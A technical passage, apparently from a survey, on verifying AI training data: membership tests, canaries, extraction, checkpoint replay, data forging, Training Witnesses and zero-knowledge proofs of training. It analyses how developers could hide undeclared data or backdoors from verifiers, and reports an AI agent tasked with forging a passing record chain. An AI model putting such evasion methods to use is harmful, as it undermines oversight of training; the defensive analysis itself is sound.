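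Even so, the main test caught only 3.8 percent of documents that the model had seen once, at a false positive rate of 1 percent. If a verifier initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a document was in the training data, a positive result raises that to about 49 percent and a negative one lowers it to 19.5 percent. A stronger statistic with a separate threshold for each type of document caught 31.4 percent. Repetition also made documents easier to detect, and the test caught most research papers that the model had seen between four and eight times.

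Collections are much easier to detect. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues could detect training on the collection 80 percent of the time, at a 5 percent false positive rate. When they replaced the near-perfect comparison model with an earlier published checkpoint, they needed 87 pairs. This is encouraging for the owner of a large collection like D', provided they have similar files that nobody trained on. With the wrong comparison, the result can be badly misleading. When the researchers compared 13 research papers left out of the training data with posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9 percent of the time, because training on other research papers had made the model better at research papers in general.

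Without a comparison model, tests of whether a text was used in training give only a weak signal. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 methods on carefully matched texts, and the best reached an AUC of 0.68. The AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random training text above a random unused one, so guessing would score 0.5. People can also manipulate these tests. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) describes how a disgruntled author could use a test to frame an honest developer by planting text on the web for the developer to scrape.

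### Canaries and watermarks

Zhang and colleagues do accept tests in which the accuser made a random choice before the training took place. A canary is a random string that someone hides in their data for this purpose. Suppose a news site adds a random nine-digit number to an article. Later, someone measures how well the model predicts every possible nine-digit number in that position and looks at where the real one ranks. If k is the cutoff rank and X is the set of possible strings, then

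false positive rate ≤ k / |X|

For any model, at most k strings can rank in the top k, so a string chosen at random from a set X, independently of the model, has at most a k/|X| chance of ranking there. With a billion possible strings and a cutoff of 1,000, the chance of a false accusation is at most one in a million. Calculating this bound does not require training another model.

For the exclusivity claim, the accuser must also check that no copy of the canary is in D. Canaries must be in place before training, so they can't help an author whose book came out years ago. A developer may strip hidden text when it cleans web pages, and a string that the model sees only once may affect it too little to rank highly.

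Watermarks spread the random choice through the text. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) has the owner generate several rewordings of each document, each with a subtle statistical pattern set by a different key. The owner publishes one version and keeps the rest private. A model that never trained on the published version should not systematically favor its pattern. Some canaries may also survive rewriting, which matters when developers train on retellings. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) uses canaries that influence the topic as well as the wording, so they can still be detected after full paraphrasing, with a reported AUC above 0.86. An AUC is not a false positive rate, so an accuser would still have to show how rarely the test flags a model that never trained on the data.

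The order of the training data can also act as a kind of canary. Developers usually shuffle their data at random, and models tend to remember late training data better than early data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses this to test whether one model descends from another. If a model predicts the late records of another developer's shuffle unusually well, it probably started from that developer's weights. In a trial on a model that had trained on the shuffle being tested, 20 million tokens of text gave p-values below 1 percent with every comparison model tried. The method could expose undeclared starting weights, but only if the owner of the earlier model kept a record of its data order.

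### Getting the text back out

Zhang and colleagues also accept verbatim extraction, in which someone prompts the model with a short passage and gets a long, exact continuation. They argue that the false positive rate is roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. As a rough illustration, if each of 50 tokens had only two plausible options, there would be about 10^15 continuations. Someone who tried a million prompts would have about a one in a billion chance of getting the right one by luck.

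In 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues asked commercial models to continue books from their opening lines (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Given only a plain request, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8 percent of the first Harry Potter book and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 70.3 percent, counting only long, nearly exact passages. If a developer had committed to a dataset without that book or long excerpts from it, output like this would be nearly conclusive evidence that the model was trained on data outside the commitment.

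Short passages are less reliable evidence. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of several books, but that some other models had memorized only a few isolated passages, which may have come from quotations elsewhere. For *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues collected 50-token sequences that a model could complete word for word from the first half, deleted every exact copy from the training data, and trained again from scratch. The new model still completed about 40 percent of them. When they also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1 percent. Near-duplicates and shorter overlaps explained many of the surviving completions, and others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting. An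 accuser therefore has to search D for fragments and near-copies as well as for the exact text.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues also built datasets that taught a model to complete a text the datasets did not contain, for example by including many short overlapping pieces of it. If a developer committed to such a dataset D, the model would reproduce the text and an exact search of D would not find it, but the exclusivity claim would still be true.

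Failure to extract a text from a model does not show that the developer left it out of training, because models don't memorize everything they train on and developers add filters that block long quotations. Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract eleven copyrighted books, and most of their experiments recovered 10 percent or less.

All these tests also require the outsider to have some idea of what to look for. The novelist can test for her own book, and a company for its own code. If D' is a collection the developer wrote itself or bought privately, outsiders may have no copy to test with.

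## Replaying parts of the training record

A developer can let a verifier check much more than the finished model by handing over the training record. The verifier loads a saved checkpoint, repeats the training that followed it, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. This takes fewer resources than any other technical way to test statement B, that training on the committed dataset produces the weights. The developer has to show its data and weights to the verifier, or to someone both sides trust to hold them.

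### Proof-of-Learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method to solve two other problems. A model's owner may need to prove that they trained it when someone who stole it claims to have done so. A company that sends training work to other people's computers needs to check that they did the work. In both cases the trainer logs checkpoints, the batches used between them and the settings, and the verifier repeats parts of the training.

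The verifier saves computation by repeating only some of the updates. Jia and colleagues suggested checking the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, because they expected a faked log to contain bigger jumps than a real one. But in *On the Fundamental Limits of Formally (Dis)Proving Robustness in Proof-of-Learning*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed that an attacker who knows this rule can influence which updates the verifier picks, and then only has to make those updates valid.

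Proof-of-Learning also aims to stop only forgeries that cost less than training the model. That makes sense for theft, because a thief wants to avoid the cost of training. But a developer who adds private code to its run has already paid for the whole run and a little more, and might be willing to pay as much again to hide the code.

### Proof-of-Training-Data

Choi and colleagues set a stricter goal, which they call Proof-of-Training-Data. The developer gives the verifier a dataset D, the settings and seeds, and the checkpoints. If D is the dataset that produced the weights, the record must pass with probability at least 1 − δ1. If D is any other dataset, the record must fail with probability at least 1 − δ2, even if the developer used far more computing power on the forgery than on the training. Both δ1 and δ2 must be well below one half. Choi and colleagues do not claim to have met this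 definition, but they offer a set of tests that together catch the attacks known at the time.

The tests are meant to check two conditions. Uniqueness means that the developer can't find a second dataset that would lead to the same final weights in an honest run. Faithfulness means that the verifier can detect checkpoints that didn't come from training on the declared data.

To test faithfulness, the verifier retrains a segment. Write W(i−1) and W(i) for the checkpoints at its start and end, and V(i) for the weights that the verifier gets. The normalized reproduction error is

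error = ‖V(i) − W(i)‖ / average of ‖V(i) − W(i−1)‖ and ‖W(i) − W(i−1)‖

The double bars stand for the straight-line distance between two lists of weights. The numerator is the distance between the verifier's result and the reported checkpoint, and the denominator is how far the weights moved during the segment. If both runs moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.2 units apart, the error is 2 percent. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below a chosen tolerance.

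Dividing the replay error by the distance moved defeats a known attack. The original scheme used a fixed tolerance, so an attacker could invent checkpoints along a straight line from the starting weights to the final ones, spaced more closely than the tolerance. The attacker then supplied data that barely changed the weights, so every replay ended within the tolerance of the next checkpoint. With the normalized error, a replay that stays where it started while the reported checkpoint moves has an error of 200 percent, however small the move. More frequent checkpoints also help. Fang, Jia and colleagues report in *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* that the attack failed on one image dataset when the verifier asked for a checkpoint every 10 steps.

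To get uniqueness, Choi and colleagues rely on the seed that the developer computes from its records:

s = H(H(d1) ∘ H(d2) ∘ … ∘ H(dn) ∘ s_rand)

Here H is a hash function, the small circles mean joining strings end to end, and s_rand is the developer's 32-bit number. The verifier recomputes s and checks that the training record has the starting weights and data order that follow from s.

The seed rules out two ways of faking a run. A developer can't start from weights that are already close to the final ones, because the seed fixes the starting weights. It also can't craft records that push the weights in a chosen direction, because it would need to know the weights when the model trains on each record. Those weights depend on the seed, which depends on the records. The argument fails for simple linear models, which reach nearly the same final weights from any starting point, and Choi and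 colleagues support it only informally for larger networks.

### A cheap test for the declared data

Retraining every segment would take as much computing power as the original run. Choi and colleagues point out that a government doing this for every model would need as much as all the developers combined. They therefore looked for a test that requires running the model but not training it.

They found that a language model briefly overfits to whatever it has just read. For a record d and weights W, they define

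memorization(d, W) = average loss on held-out records − loss on d

The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, so memorization is high when the model predicts d unusually well. In an honest run, memorization of a segment's records is highest at the checkpoint right after that segment, then slowly falls. Invented checkpoints don't have this pattern. If a developer joins the start of one run to the end of another, the model after the join shows no memorization of the segments before it.

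The verifier needs only a small sample of records for this. In the experiments it was 1 percent of each segment. The verifier computes the loss of those records at two checkpoints, and the loss of two comparison samples of the same size at one. Computing a loss takes about a third as much work as training on the record, so the total cost is

4 × 1% × 1/3 ≈ 1.3 percent of the original training

This does not include any retraining. In the GPT-2 run, each of the 18 segments that the verifier retrains adds another 5.6 percent.

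### The data-addition experiment

The developer in the running example would pass all the tests that don't involve retraining. It starts from the right weights and trains on the declared records in the right order, but it also trains on D'.

Choi and colleagues simulated this attack on their GPT-2 run. They picked one segment, either the 1st, the 10th or the 18th, and added undeclared data to it. They added either 50 percent more text from OpenWebText, the declared source, or 5 percent more data in the form of code from GitHub. They repeated the experiment with four random seeds and compared the results with honest runs.

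The memorization test found no difference, because the model had learned the declared records as usual and the verifier could not test for records it didn't know about. *OVIG* (2026), a later proposal for verifying training, makes a similar point about all checks based only on a model's final behaviour or on traces of its data.

The extra data did show up in the distance between neighbouring checkpoints, which jumped at the altered segment because the additional training had moved the weights further. The researchers then retrained that segment on the declared data alone. The result was clearly further from the reported checkpoint than the results of repeated honest runs were from each other. Retraining detected both the 50 percent addition and the 5 percent one.

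In the running example, the 500 batches of private code all fall in the tenth segment, which has 1,000 declared steps. They add 50 percent to the segment and come from a different source, so they should be easier to find than either addition in the experiment. The verifier would see the jump, retrain the tenth segment and catch the developer.

A more careful developer would spread the 500 batches over the whole run, adding about 28 batches, or 2.8 percent, to each segment. Every segment would then move the weights a little further, and none would stand out. For this reason, Choi and colleagues also have the verifier retrain some segments at random. Any segment it picked would contain extra batches, but the verifier would have to detect a 2.8 percent addition, and the smallest they tested was 5 percent.

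The developer could also drop a declared batch for every undeclared one it adds, so that each segment moves the weights by a normal amount. The memorization test would then become useful again, because the model would not have memorized the dropped records. In a separate experiment with 20 seeds, the test consistently distinguished an honest segment from one with just 5 percent of its records missing. A developer might instead hide the extra movement by secretly lowering the learning rate. Choi and colleagues leave open whether that would work without harming the model.

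They acknowledge that their tests would miss a modest amount of data in a few segments, so the tests can't yet detect a single copyrighted book or a backdoor. This gap is serious because a developer can plant a backdoor with only a few data points, as Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) note in *OPEN-1B*. The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

The verifier also needs hardware that can reproduce the segments, which is a problem if the developer used an unusual or very expensive cluster. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could retrain a chosen segment itself and save checkpoints more often. The verifier would then choose one of the shorter pieces between those checkpoints and repeat the request until the piece was small enough for it to check.

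The verifier also sees the training data, the weights and the code. A developer might accept this from a regulator but is unlikely to accept it from a customer who also works with its competitors. One option is to run the tests on an isolated cluster, with the developer giving the verifier only hashes beforehand.

### How many segments to replay

Suppose the developer altered one of the 18 segments and the verifier can't detect it from the distances. If the verifier replays 3 segments at random, it has a 1 in 6 chance of including the altered one. For at least a 95 percent chance, it must replay all 18, since replaying 17 gives only 94.4 percent.

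Sampling works better when there are more pieces to choose from. If a share s of the pieces is altered and the verifier replays k of them at random, the chance of hitting at least one altered piece is at least

1 − (1 − s)^k

| Share of steps altered | Steps to replay for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The length of the run doesn't appear in the formula. Replaying 2,995 steps means repeating 17 percent of the 18,000-step GPT-2 run, but only 0.3 percent of a run with a million steps. (In the GPT-2 run, about 2,760 would be enough, because the verifier never needs to draw the same step twice.) A longer run therefore favours the verifier as long as the altered share stays the same. But if the developer needs only a fixed number of records to plant a backdoor, the altered share shrinks as the run gets longer, and the verifier has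 to replay more steps. When only one step is altered, the verifier has to replay 95 percent of the run to have a 95 percent chance of including it.

Replaying single steps is also harder than these figures suggest. To replay step 9,500, the verifier needs the weights and the optimizer's state from just before that step. If the nearest checkpoint is at step 9,000, it has to repeat 500 other steps first. A random sample of 2,995 steps would include some near the end of every segment, so the verifier would have to repeat almost the whole run. The developer could instead save a checkpoint at every step. With the optimizer's state, each would take up about 1.5 gigabytes, and all 18,000 about 27 terabytes, even though the model is tiny by current standards.

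Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) reduce the storage in *SciCheck*, a system for checking training runs in scientific research. At the end of each pass through the data, the developer publishes a Merkle root of the checkpoints from that pass. A random draw then selects the segments the verifier will replay, and the developer keeps those and deletes the rest. This cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

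The random draw of segments to replay has to come after the commitment, because a developer who knew the result in advance could train honestly only in those segments. Nguyen and colleagues take the randomness from something that doesn't exist when the developer commits, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. The verifier should also keep the developer from learning that the last draw has taken place, since a developer who knew this could cheat freely from then on.

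They tested the system on networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, and the share of fabricated runs they caught roughly matched the formula above. Replaying the chosen segments took less than 1.5 seconds per run. The whole procedure was still 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work for the verifier as training the model once, mainly because the verifier also trained a reference model to get statistics to compare with the developer's. None of the statistical detectors they tested could distinguish honest runs from fabricated ones that copied genuine statistics, so the verifier depended on the replay to catch those.

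### Numerical tolerance and data forging

These probabilities assume that a verifier who replays an altered segment will recognize it. The verifier may not, because even an honest segment rarely produces exactly the same result twice. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel and rounds after each addition, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions. The verifier therefore has to allow some error. Fang and colleagues argue that nobody has a precise model of how this noise affects training, so nobody can prove that a given tolerance excludes every false record.

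Data forging exploits the tolerance. The developer replaces a batch in the training record with another that would have changed the weights in nearly the same way. The checkpoints are genuine and only the list of batches is false. Thudi and colleagues found replacements by drawing many candidate batches at random from the remaining data and keeping the closest match. Forging is easier with large batches because each example has less effect on the average.

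In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues tested how well this works. They trained four small models, repeated the training steps ten times to measure the honest error, then tried published forging attacks on them. With 32-bit numbers, the honest error was never much more than one millionth. When the attacks replaced a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error, so a verifier with a sensible tolerance would easily have detected the forgery.

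The attacks' errors were closer to the honest noise with bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit number format that speeds up training. Replacing a whole batch still gave errors about 100 times too large, but replacing only one record in a batch of 100 gave errors from about the size of the honest noise to ten times as large. The same record could be easy to replace at one point in the run and hard at another, and a forger has to replace it every time it appears. Suliman and colleagues conclude that the existing attacks can't fool an informed verifier. Their largest model had 5.7 million weights, less than a twentieth as many as the GPT-2 in the running example, so it is uncertain how far their conclusion holds for large models trained in low precision.

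It can be hard to choose the right tolerance. In one test, honestly repeating the training produced an error of about 10^-8 on the same type of graphics processor and about 10^-6 across two different types, both set to run deterministically. A verifier that measured the error only on its own hardware might choose 10^-8 and reject an honest developer who had used the other type. If it raised the tolerance to 10^-6 to avoid this, a forger's errors could be 100 times as large and still pass.

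Better forgeries may exist. Suliman and colleagues proved that for some networks, infinitely many batches produce exactly the same update. However, the batches they constructed did not consist of valid images, and they suspect that finding valid ones is computationally infeasible. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions about the data, that a randomly drawn record is extremely unlikely to work as a forgery, so a developer would have to engineer one.

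A dataset commitment helps here if the developer published it before the run. Every record in a forged batch would then need a valid membership path, so the developer couldn't invent new records. If the seed also comes from the dataset, the verifier knows exactly which records belong in each batch, and the developer can't choose replacements. For this reason, Choi and colleagues say their seed rules out the published forging attacks. Forging is a much greater threat when the developer can still rearrange the training record after the run.

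A developer can also remove the tolerance by making the arithmetic give identical results on every machine. Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights this way, at about five times the cost of ordinary optimized training. They published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 of its 80,957 steps, so anyone can replay any step on an ordinary computer and check that every bit matches. No single volunteer could repeat the whole run, but many could cover it between them, which would leave no unchecked steps where undeclared data could have been used. This requires a developer willing to publish everything.

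### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma avoid both the stored checkpoints and most of the verifier's work by replaying steps on the developer's own cluster while training is under way. In their system, Training Witnesses, a recording program runs alongside the training program and writes the chain of signed records. At each step, it does the following:

- It records a hash of the batch, and fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer's state before and after the step.
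- It computes a random-looking number from these records, which decides whether to replay the step. In the experiments, it replayed 1 percent of steps.
- If it replays the step, it compares the result with the fingerprints it recorded.
- It adds a hash of the previous record, signs the new record with a key that it uses only once, and moves on.

The developer can't tell beforehand which steps the program will replay, because the choice depends on the result of the step. Because the program replays a step right away, nobody has to store its weights for later. The verifier receives the chain of records and the initial and final weights, and checks that the signatures are valid, that each step starts where the previous one ended, and that the replays matched the original results. It can do this on a single processor core. The ledger in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* has similar entries but no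 replays.

To save time, the program computes its fingerprint from a small projection of the weights. It multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrow matrix of random numbers and hashes the product. Nearly any change to the weights changes the product. If the narrow matrix has l columns, a change that leaves the product the same has to alter at least l + 1 weights in each row it touches.

Because the random matrix is public, a developer could look for such a change on purpose. Liu and Sharma tried this on a model with 100 million weights, searching for new weights that would change its behaviour on chosen texts while keeping the fingerprint and its other behaviour the same. Every set of new weights they report could be detected from its fingerprint.

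For a model with 2.02 billion weights, trained on two graphics processors, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The records also allow better searches than a list of file hashes, because the program stores a hash of every run of tokens of a fixed length (32 in the paper's example code) as well as a hash of each batch. The novelist could search for any passage of that length, and an added line break elsewhere in the book would no longer prevent a match.

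Liu and Sharma also tested whether the system catches developers who insert, swap or leave out training sequences. With 1 percent of steps replayed, it caught them almost every time, at the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. They spread the altered sequences evenly over the run, however, and this makes a great difference. If the program replays each altered step with a probability of 1 percent, the chance of catching at least one of k altered steps is

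1 − 0.99^k

If the developer in the running example spreads its 500 batches of private code over 500 recorded steps, the chance of finding a false record is 99.3 percent. If it trains on all 500 batches within one recorded step, only one record is false and the chance falls to 1 percent. The chance depends on the number of false steps, and one false step can contain any amount of undeclared training. Choi and colleagues' comparison of neighbouring checkpoints would probably reveal such a large jump, so it makes sense for a verifier to ask for ordinary checkpoints too.

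The mathematical guarantee is weaker still against a developer who manages to change the weights without changing the fingerprint, and who leaves the optimizer's state as it should be. When the program replays a step, it also compares one randomly chosen weight with its recorded value. If the developer changed 1,000 of 124 million weights, the chance of catching it at any one step is

1% × 1,000 / 124,000,000 ≈ 8 in 100 million

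The proof does not rule out a useful change that the fingerprint misses, so protection against this kind of developer rests mostly on the experiment, in which nobody found such a change.

The system leaves statement C largely to the verifier. Liu and Sharma assume that a verifier inspecting the starting weights would notice if a developer had hidden much in them. This is a strong assumption, since nobody can read training data off a list of weights. For a run that starts from random weights, the verifier could require a seed derived from the dataset and generate the starting weights itself.

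The scheme also depends on the recording program, which runs on a computer that the developer controls. Liu and Sharma protect the program by obfuscation, which scrambles the code so that it still works but is very hard to understand. They assume that the developer can't imitate the program, extract its code or modify it unnoticed. A developer who could do any of these could sign a valid-looking chain of records for any run.

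As a test, they gave the software to an AI agent based on the model Kimi K3 and asked it to produce a false chain that would pass. The agent had not succeeded after eight hours. They describe this as a minimal exercise, not a full professional security audit, and a developer with a valuable secret could keep trying for months. They used obfuscation as a compromise for speed. Their formal proofs instead assume that the recording program comes with cryptographic evidence that it ran as written, for example from a virtual machine that produces a zero-knowledge proof of each computation.

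## Zero-knowledge proofs of every training step

With replay, the developer has to show someone its data and weights, or the verifier has to rely on a scrambled program running on the developer's machines. A zero-knowledge proof of training avoids both. The developer proves that its committed weights came from running the declared program on its committed dataset, without revealing the weights or the data. The proof covers every step, so the result doesn't depend on a random choice of steps to check. The drawback is that proving a step usually takes hundreds or thousands of times as long as running it.

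### The statement and its guarantees

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) formally defined the idea. The developer publishes a commitment C_W to the weights W and a commitment C_D to the dataset D. The specification of the training algorithm, including the number of steps, the learning rate and the batch size, is also public. The private part, called the witness, contains W, D, the random strings that open the two commitments, and every intermediate value computed during training. The witness must open both commitments and make statement B true.

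A proof system for this relation must be complete, sound and zero-knowledge. Completeness means an honest developer who follows the protocol can convince the verifier. Soundness means a developer without a valid witness has a negligible chance of doing so, whatever it tries. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. Cryptographers define this precisely using a simulator, a program that has no access to the witness but produces messages that nobody can feasibly distinguish from those of a real proof. If a simulator exists, the real messages can't contain anything useful about the data.

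A developer should check that a proof is zero-knowledge as well as sound, since soundness protects only the verifier. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), people in the cryptocurrency industry often use "ZK" for proofs that are merely short. A short proof can be sound and still leak information about the training data.

### Proving one step

The developer first translates the training step into equations over a finite field, usually the integers modulo a large prime p. Every activation and gradient that the step computes becomes part of the witness, and every operation becomes an equation that those values must satisfy.

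**Batch membership.** The proof has to show that the batch contains the records that the declared rule selects from D. With a Merkle root, the developer can prove that it knows a valid membership path for each record without revealing the record or the path. Akgül and colleagues offer two ways to select a batch: a public one that lets anyone recompute which positions in the dataset the batch came from, and a private one that hides them.

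**Forward pass.** The model makes its predictions, mostly by multiplying matrices. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum:

C[i,j] = Σ_k A[i,k] × B[k,j]

The sumcheck protocol lets the verifier check a huge sum without adding it up. Suppose the developer claims that a sum of 2^n terms equals v. The protocol treats the terms as values of a polynomial in n variables, with each variable set to 0 or 1. In each round, the developer sends a short polynomial that should equal the sum with one variable left open. The verifier checks that this short polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the current claim, then picks a random point, and the short polynomial's value there becomes the next claim. After n rounds, or 30 for a sum of about a billion terms, only one value of the original polynomial is left to check, at the point made up of the verifier's random picks, and the developer opens its commitment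 there.

A developer who starts with a false total has to send a false polynomial in some round. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at most at d of the p possible points, so checking a random point almost certainly reveals the difference. With 30 rounds, polynomials of degree 2 and a prime p near 2^254, the chance that the false total is accepted is at most 60 in 2^254.

Other operations, such as the softmax function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, are awkward to write as additions and multiplications. For these, the developer proves that every input-output pair it used appears in a public table. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses tables with 65,536 entries. It splits each softmax input into five digits and looks up each digit separately, because one table for the whole range would be far too large.

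In the **backward pass**, the training program calculates how a small change to each weight would change the loss. The same two tools cover this part, but there is more to prove, including the derivatives of all the non-linear functions.

**Optimizer update.** Finally, the proof shows that the new weights follow from the old weights, the gradients and the learning rate. With Adam, it also has to show that the optimizer's two running averages changed correctly.

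If the developer's software leaves out an equation, a false training run can pass. Arithmetic modulo a prime wraps around, so with p = 101, for example, 60 + 60 equals 19. Melissaris and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could make intermediate values wrap around so that a model the declared training didn't produce satisfies every equation. They add checks that keep each value within its proper range, and note that the weakness affects machine-learning proofs in general. Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, found and corrected another soundness error, in a verifier for linear regression. The verifier therefore doesn't need to trust a chip maker or a custodian, but does need to trust whoever checked that the equations match the training program.

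### Linking the steps

Valid proofs for each of the 18,000 steps wouldn't establish statement B unless the steps formed a chain. Each proof therefore includes commitments to the weights and optimizer state before and after its step. The values after one step must equal the values before the next.

The verifier doesn't have to check 18,000 proofs. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that uses recursion, meaning that the proof for each step also establishes that a valid proof exists for all the earlier ones. At the end, the verifier checks a single proof of 1.36 megabytes in about a tenth of a second, however long the run was. The developer doesn't need to decide the number of steps in advance. Some other systems use folding, which combines the equations for two steps using a random multiplier. The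 combined equations hold only if both original sets did, apart from a negligible chance of error.

Now take the developer that pauses its GPT-2 run after step 9,000 and trains on 500 batches of private code. This gives it new weights, W'. The proof so far ends with a commitment to W(9000), so the developer has three options:

- It can try to open that commitment to W', which would break the commitment's binding property.
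- It can try to prove that the declared batch at step 9,000 produced W', which would break soundness.
- It can continue from W(9000), in which case the private code has no effect on the final weights.

Adding a private file to a declared batch also fails, because the file has no valid membership path. A single extra record anywhere in the run prevents the developer from producing a proof, whereas replaying a sample of the steps would probably miss it. The equations here are exact, so no numerical tolerance can conceal a small change.

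### Inputs the verifier has to fix

The proof rules out undeclared data only within the run it covers. Statement C, that no other data came in through the starting weights, seed or settings, has to be checked separately. Zero knowledge makes that check more important, because a developer that can keep W(0) private could start from a fully trained model and the verifier could not inspect it.

| Input | What the developer could do if it chose the input freely | What the verifier should require |
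|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Start from a model trained on private code | Weights from a public random generator, or an earlier model with its own proof |
| Optimizer's state | Hide information in the running averages | All averages set to zero at the start |
| Seed | Try many runs and keep the most convenient | A seed that depends on C_D and on later public randomness |
| Data order | Encode information in the order of the records | An order generated from the seed, with proof that each batch follows it |
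| Program and settings | Hide data in a table of constants | A published program of limited length, with published settings |

The order of the data can carry a lot of information. If the developer can arrange 8 million documents however it likes, there are 8 million factorial possible orders. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 172 million, so the order could encode up to 21 megabytes. A proof that each batch came from D would not prevent this unless it also proved that the developer used the right batch at each step.

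If the seed is just a hash of C_D, the developer can generate many seeds for the same dataset by changing the random string ρ in the commitment, then train with several of them. A better seed also depends on a random value that becomes public only after the developer has registered C_D.

A verifier can generate the starting weights from a public seed and check that they match the commitment at the beginning of the proof. Otherwise, the developer can include the weight generation in the proof, before the first training step.

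### What the proofs cost

The published systems cover very different models and ran on different hardware, so the figures below give only a rough idea of the scale.

| System | What it proves | Proving time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | A whole logistic regression run on 262,144 records | 518 seconds, plus 3,690 for data checks | About 27 seconds |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | One step for an image model with 10 million weights, on 16 images | 22 minutes in the first version, later about 15 | 0.1 seconds for the whole run |
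| Liao and colleagues | One fine-tuning step for a model with 13 billion weights, on one record | 249 seconds, plus 554 for commitments | 3.7 seconds |
| Akgül and colleagues | One fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens, model size not given | 17 to 31 seconds | Under 0.2 seconds for the final proof |

Logistic regression is a simple method that predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum. The training run that Garg and colleagues proved takes about one second on an ordinary computer, so the proof took about 4,200 times as long. Most of the proof time was spent checking the data, and the developer can reuse those checks if it trains another model on the same dataset. Earlier researchers tried a general-purpose proof system on a linear model and ran out of memory with only 2,000 records.

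For boosted trees, Melissaris and colleagues check the finished model instead of proving the whole training run. Their system, ZKBoost, checks that every split in the trees is the best available one and that every leaf has the right value. They prove that a model passes these checks only if training on the dataset would have produced it. The developer can check many trees at once, although training has to build them one after another. On random forests, a simpler kind of tree model, their method was three to six times as fast as Sparrow, the closest earlier system. The developer and verifier carry out the protocol together, so each new verifier needs a separate session.

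The systems for neural networks have no comparable shortcut and have to prove each step. *zkLLMPoT* reports that Kaizen takes 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image-recognition model. If each of the 18,000 steps in the GPT-2 run took that long, the proof would take 4,500 hours, or about six months. The real figure would be much higher, because GPT-2 has 12 times as many weights as this VGG-11 and processes 491,520 tokens per step instead of 16 images.

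Fine-tuning is more promising, especially with adapters, because most of the model stays fixed. zkLoRA, a system by Liao and colleagues since renamed VeriLoRA, can prove a training step for a 13-billion-weight model on a single graphics processor. The step updates only adapters attached to one type of matrix in the model. Proving it takes about 13 minutes for a batch of one record, including the commitments. At that rate, proving fine-tuning on 10,000 records, one at a time, would take about 93 days.

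Memory is also a constraint. A single step allocates about 3.9 terabytes across all the layers of a 13-billion-weight model, and fits on one 80-gigabyte processor only because the software handles the layers one after another. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, which measured several of these systems in November 2026, found that a 40-gigabyte processor was too small for a 13-billion-weight fine-tuning configuration. It also found that the work of opening the commitments to the fixed weights hardly changed between inputs of 64 and 2,048 tokens, so longer inputs require less of this work per token.

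According to the same review, proving these fine-tuning steps costs about 1,000 times as much as running them. If the ratio held for pretraining, proving a $10 million run would take an additional $10 billion of computing. Once the developer had saved the intermediate weights, it could spread the work over many machines to finish sooner, but this would not reduce the total cost.

Proofs of inference have become much faster, which suggests that proofs of training might too. An earlier system, zkLLM, takes about 0.39 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists a newer system, Attestable, that takes 0.019 seconds per token for a model with 31 billion weights, on a newer processor. That is twenty times faster on a larger model. These systems can probably get faster still, since until very recently they didn't use the tensor cores that perform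 most of the computation in AI training. But even if proofs of training became twenty times faster, proving the $10 million run would still cost $500 million, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only a sample of the steps.

### Fixed-point and floating-point arithmetic

Graphics processors train models in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a certain number of significant digits and rounds after each operation. Most proof systems use whole numbers in a finite field, so the developer represents fractions in fixed-point form, as whole numbers with an agreed scale. With a scale of 65,536, for example, the developer stores 0.1 as 6,554.

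This can change the training itself. At that scale, a weight update of 0.000001 comes to 0.07 units and rounds to zero, so the weight doesn't change. A finer scale avoids the problem but needs larger numbers. Multiplying two scaled numbers also multiplies their scales, so the developer has to scale the product back down and prove that it did so correctly.

The numerical noise that complicates replay also complicates these proofs. Melissaris and colleagues point out that it leaves no single correct sequence of values for the verifier to check.

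If the developer trains its GPT-2 in floating point, as usual, and then proves a fixed-point version of the run, it ends up with two models. Rounding differences at each step carry into every later step, so the weights will differ. The proof applies to the fixed-point weights, but customers would be using the floating-point ones, which makes statement D false. Showing that both models score about the same on a benchmark wouldn't help, because a model with a backdoor can also score well.

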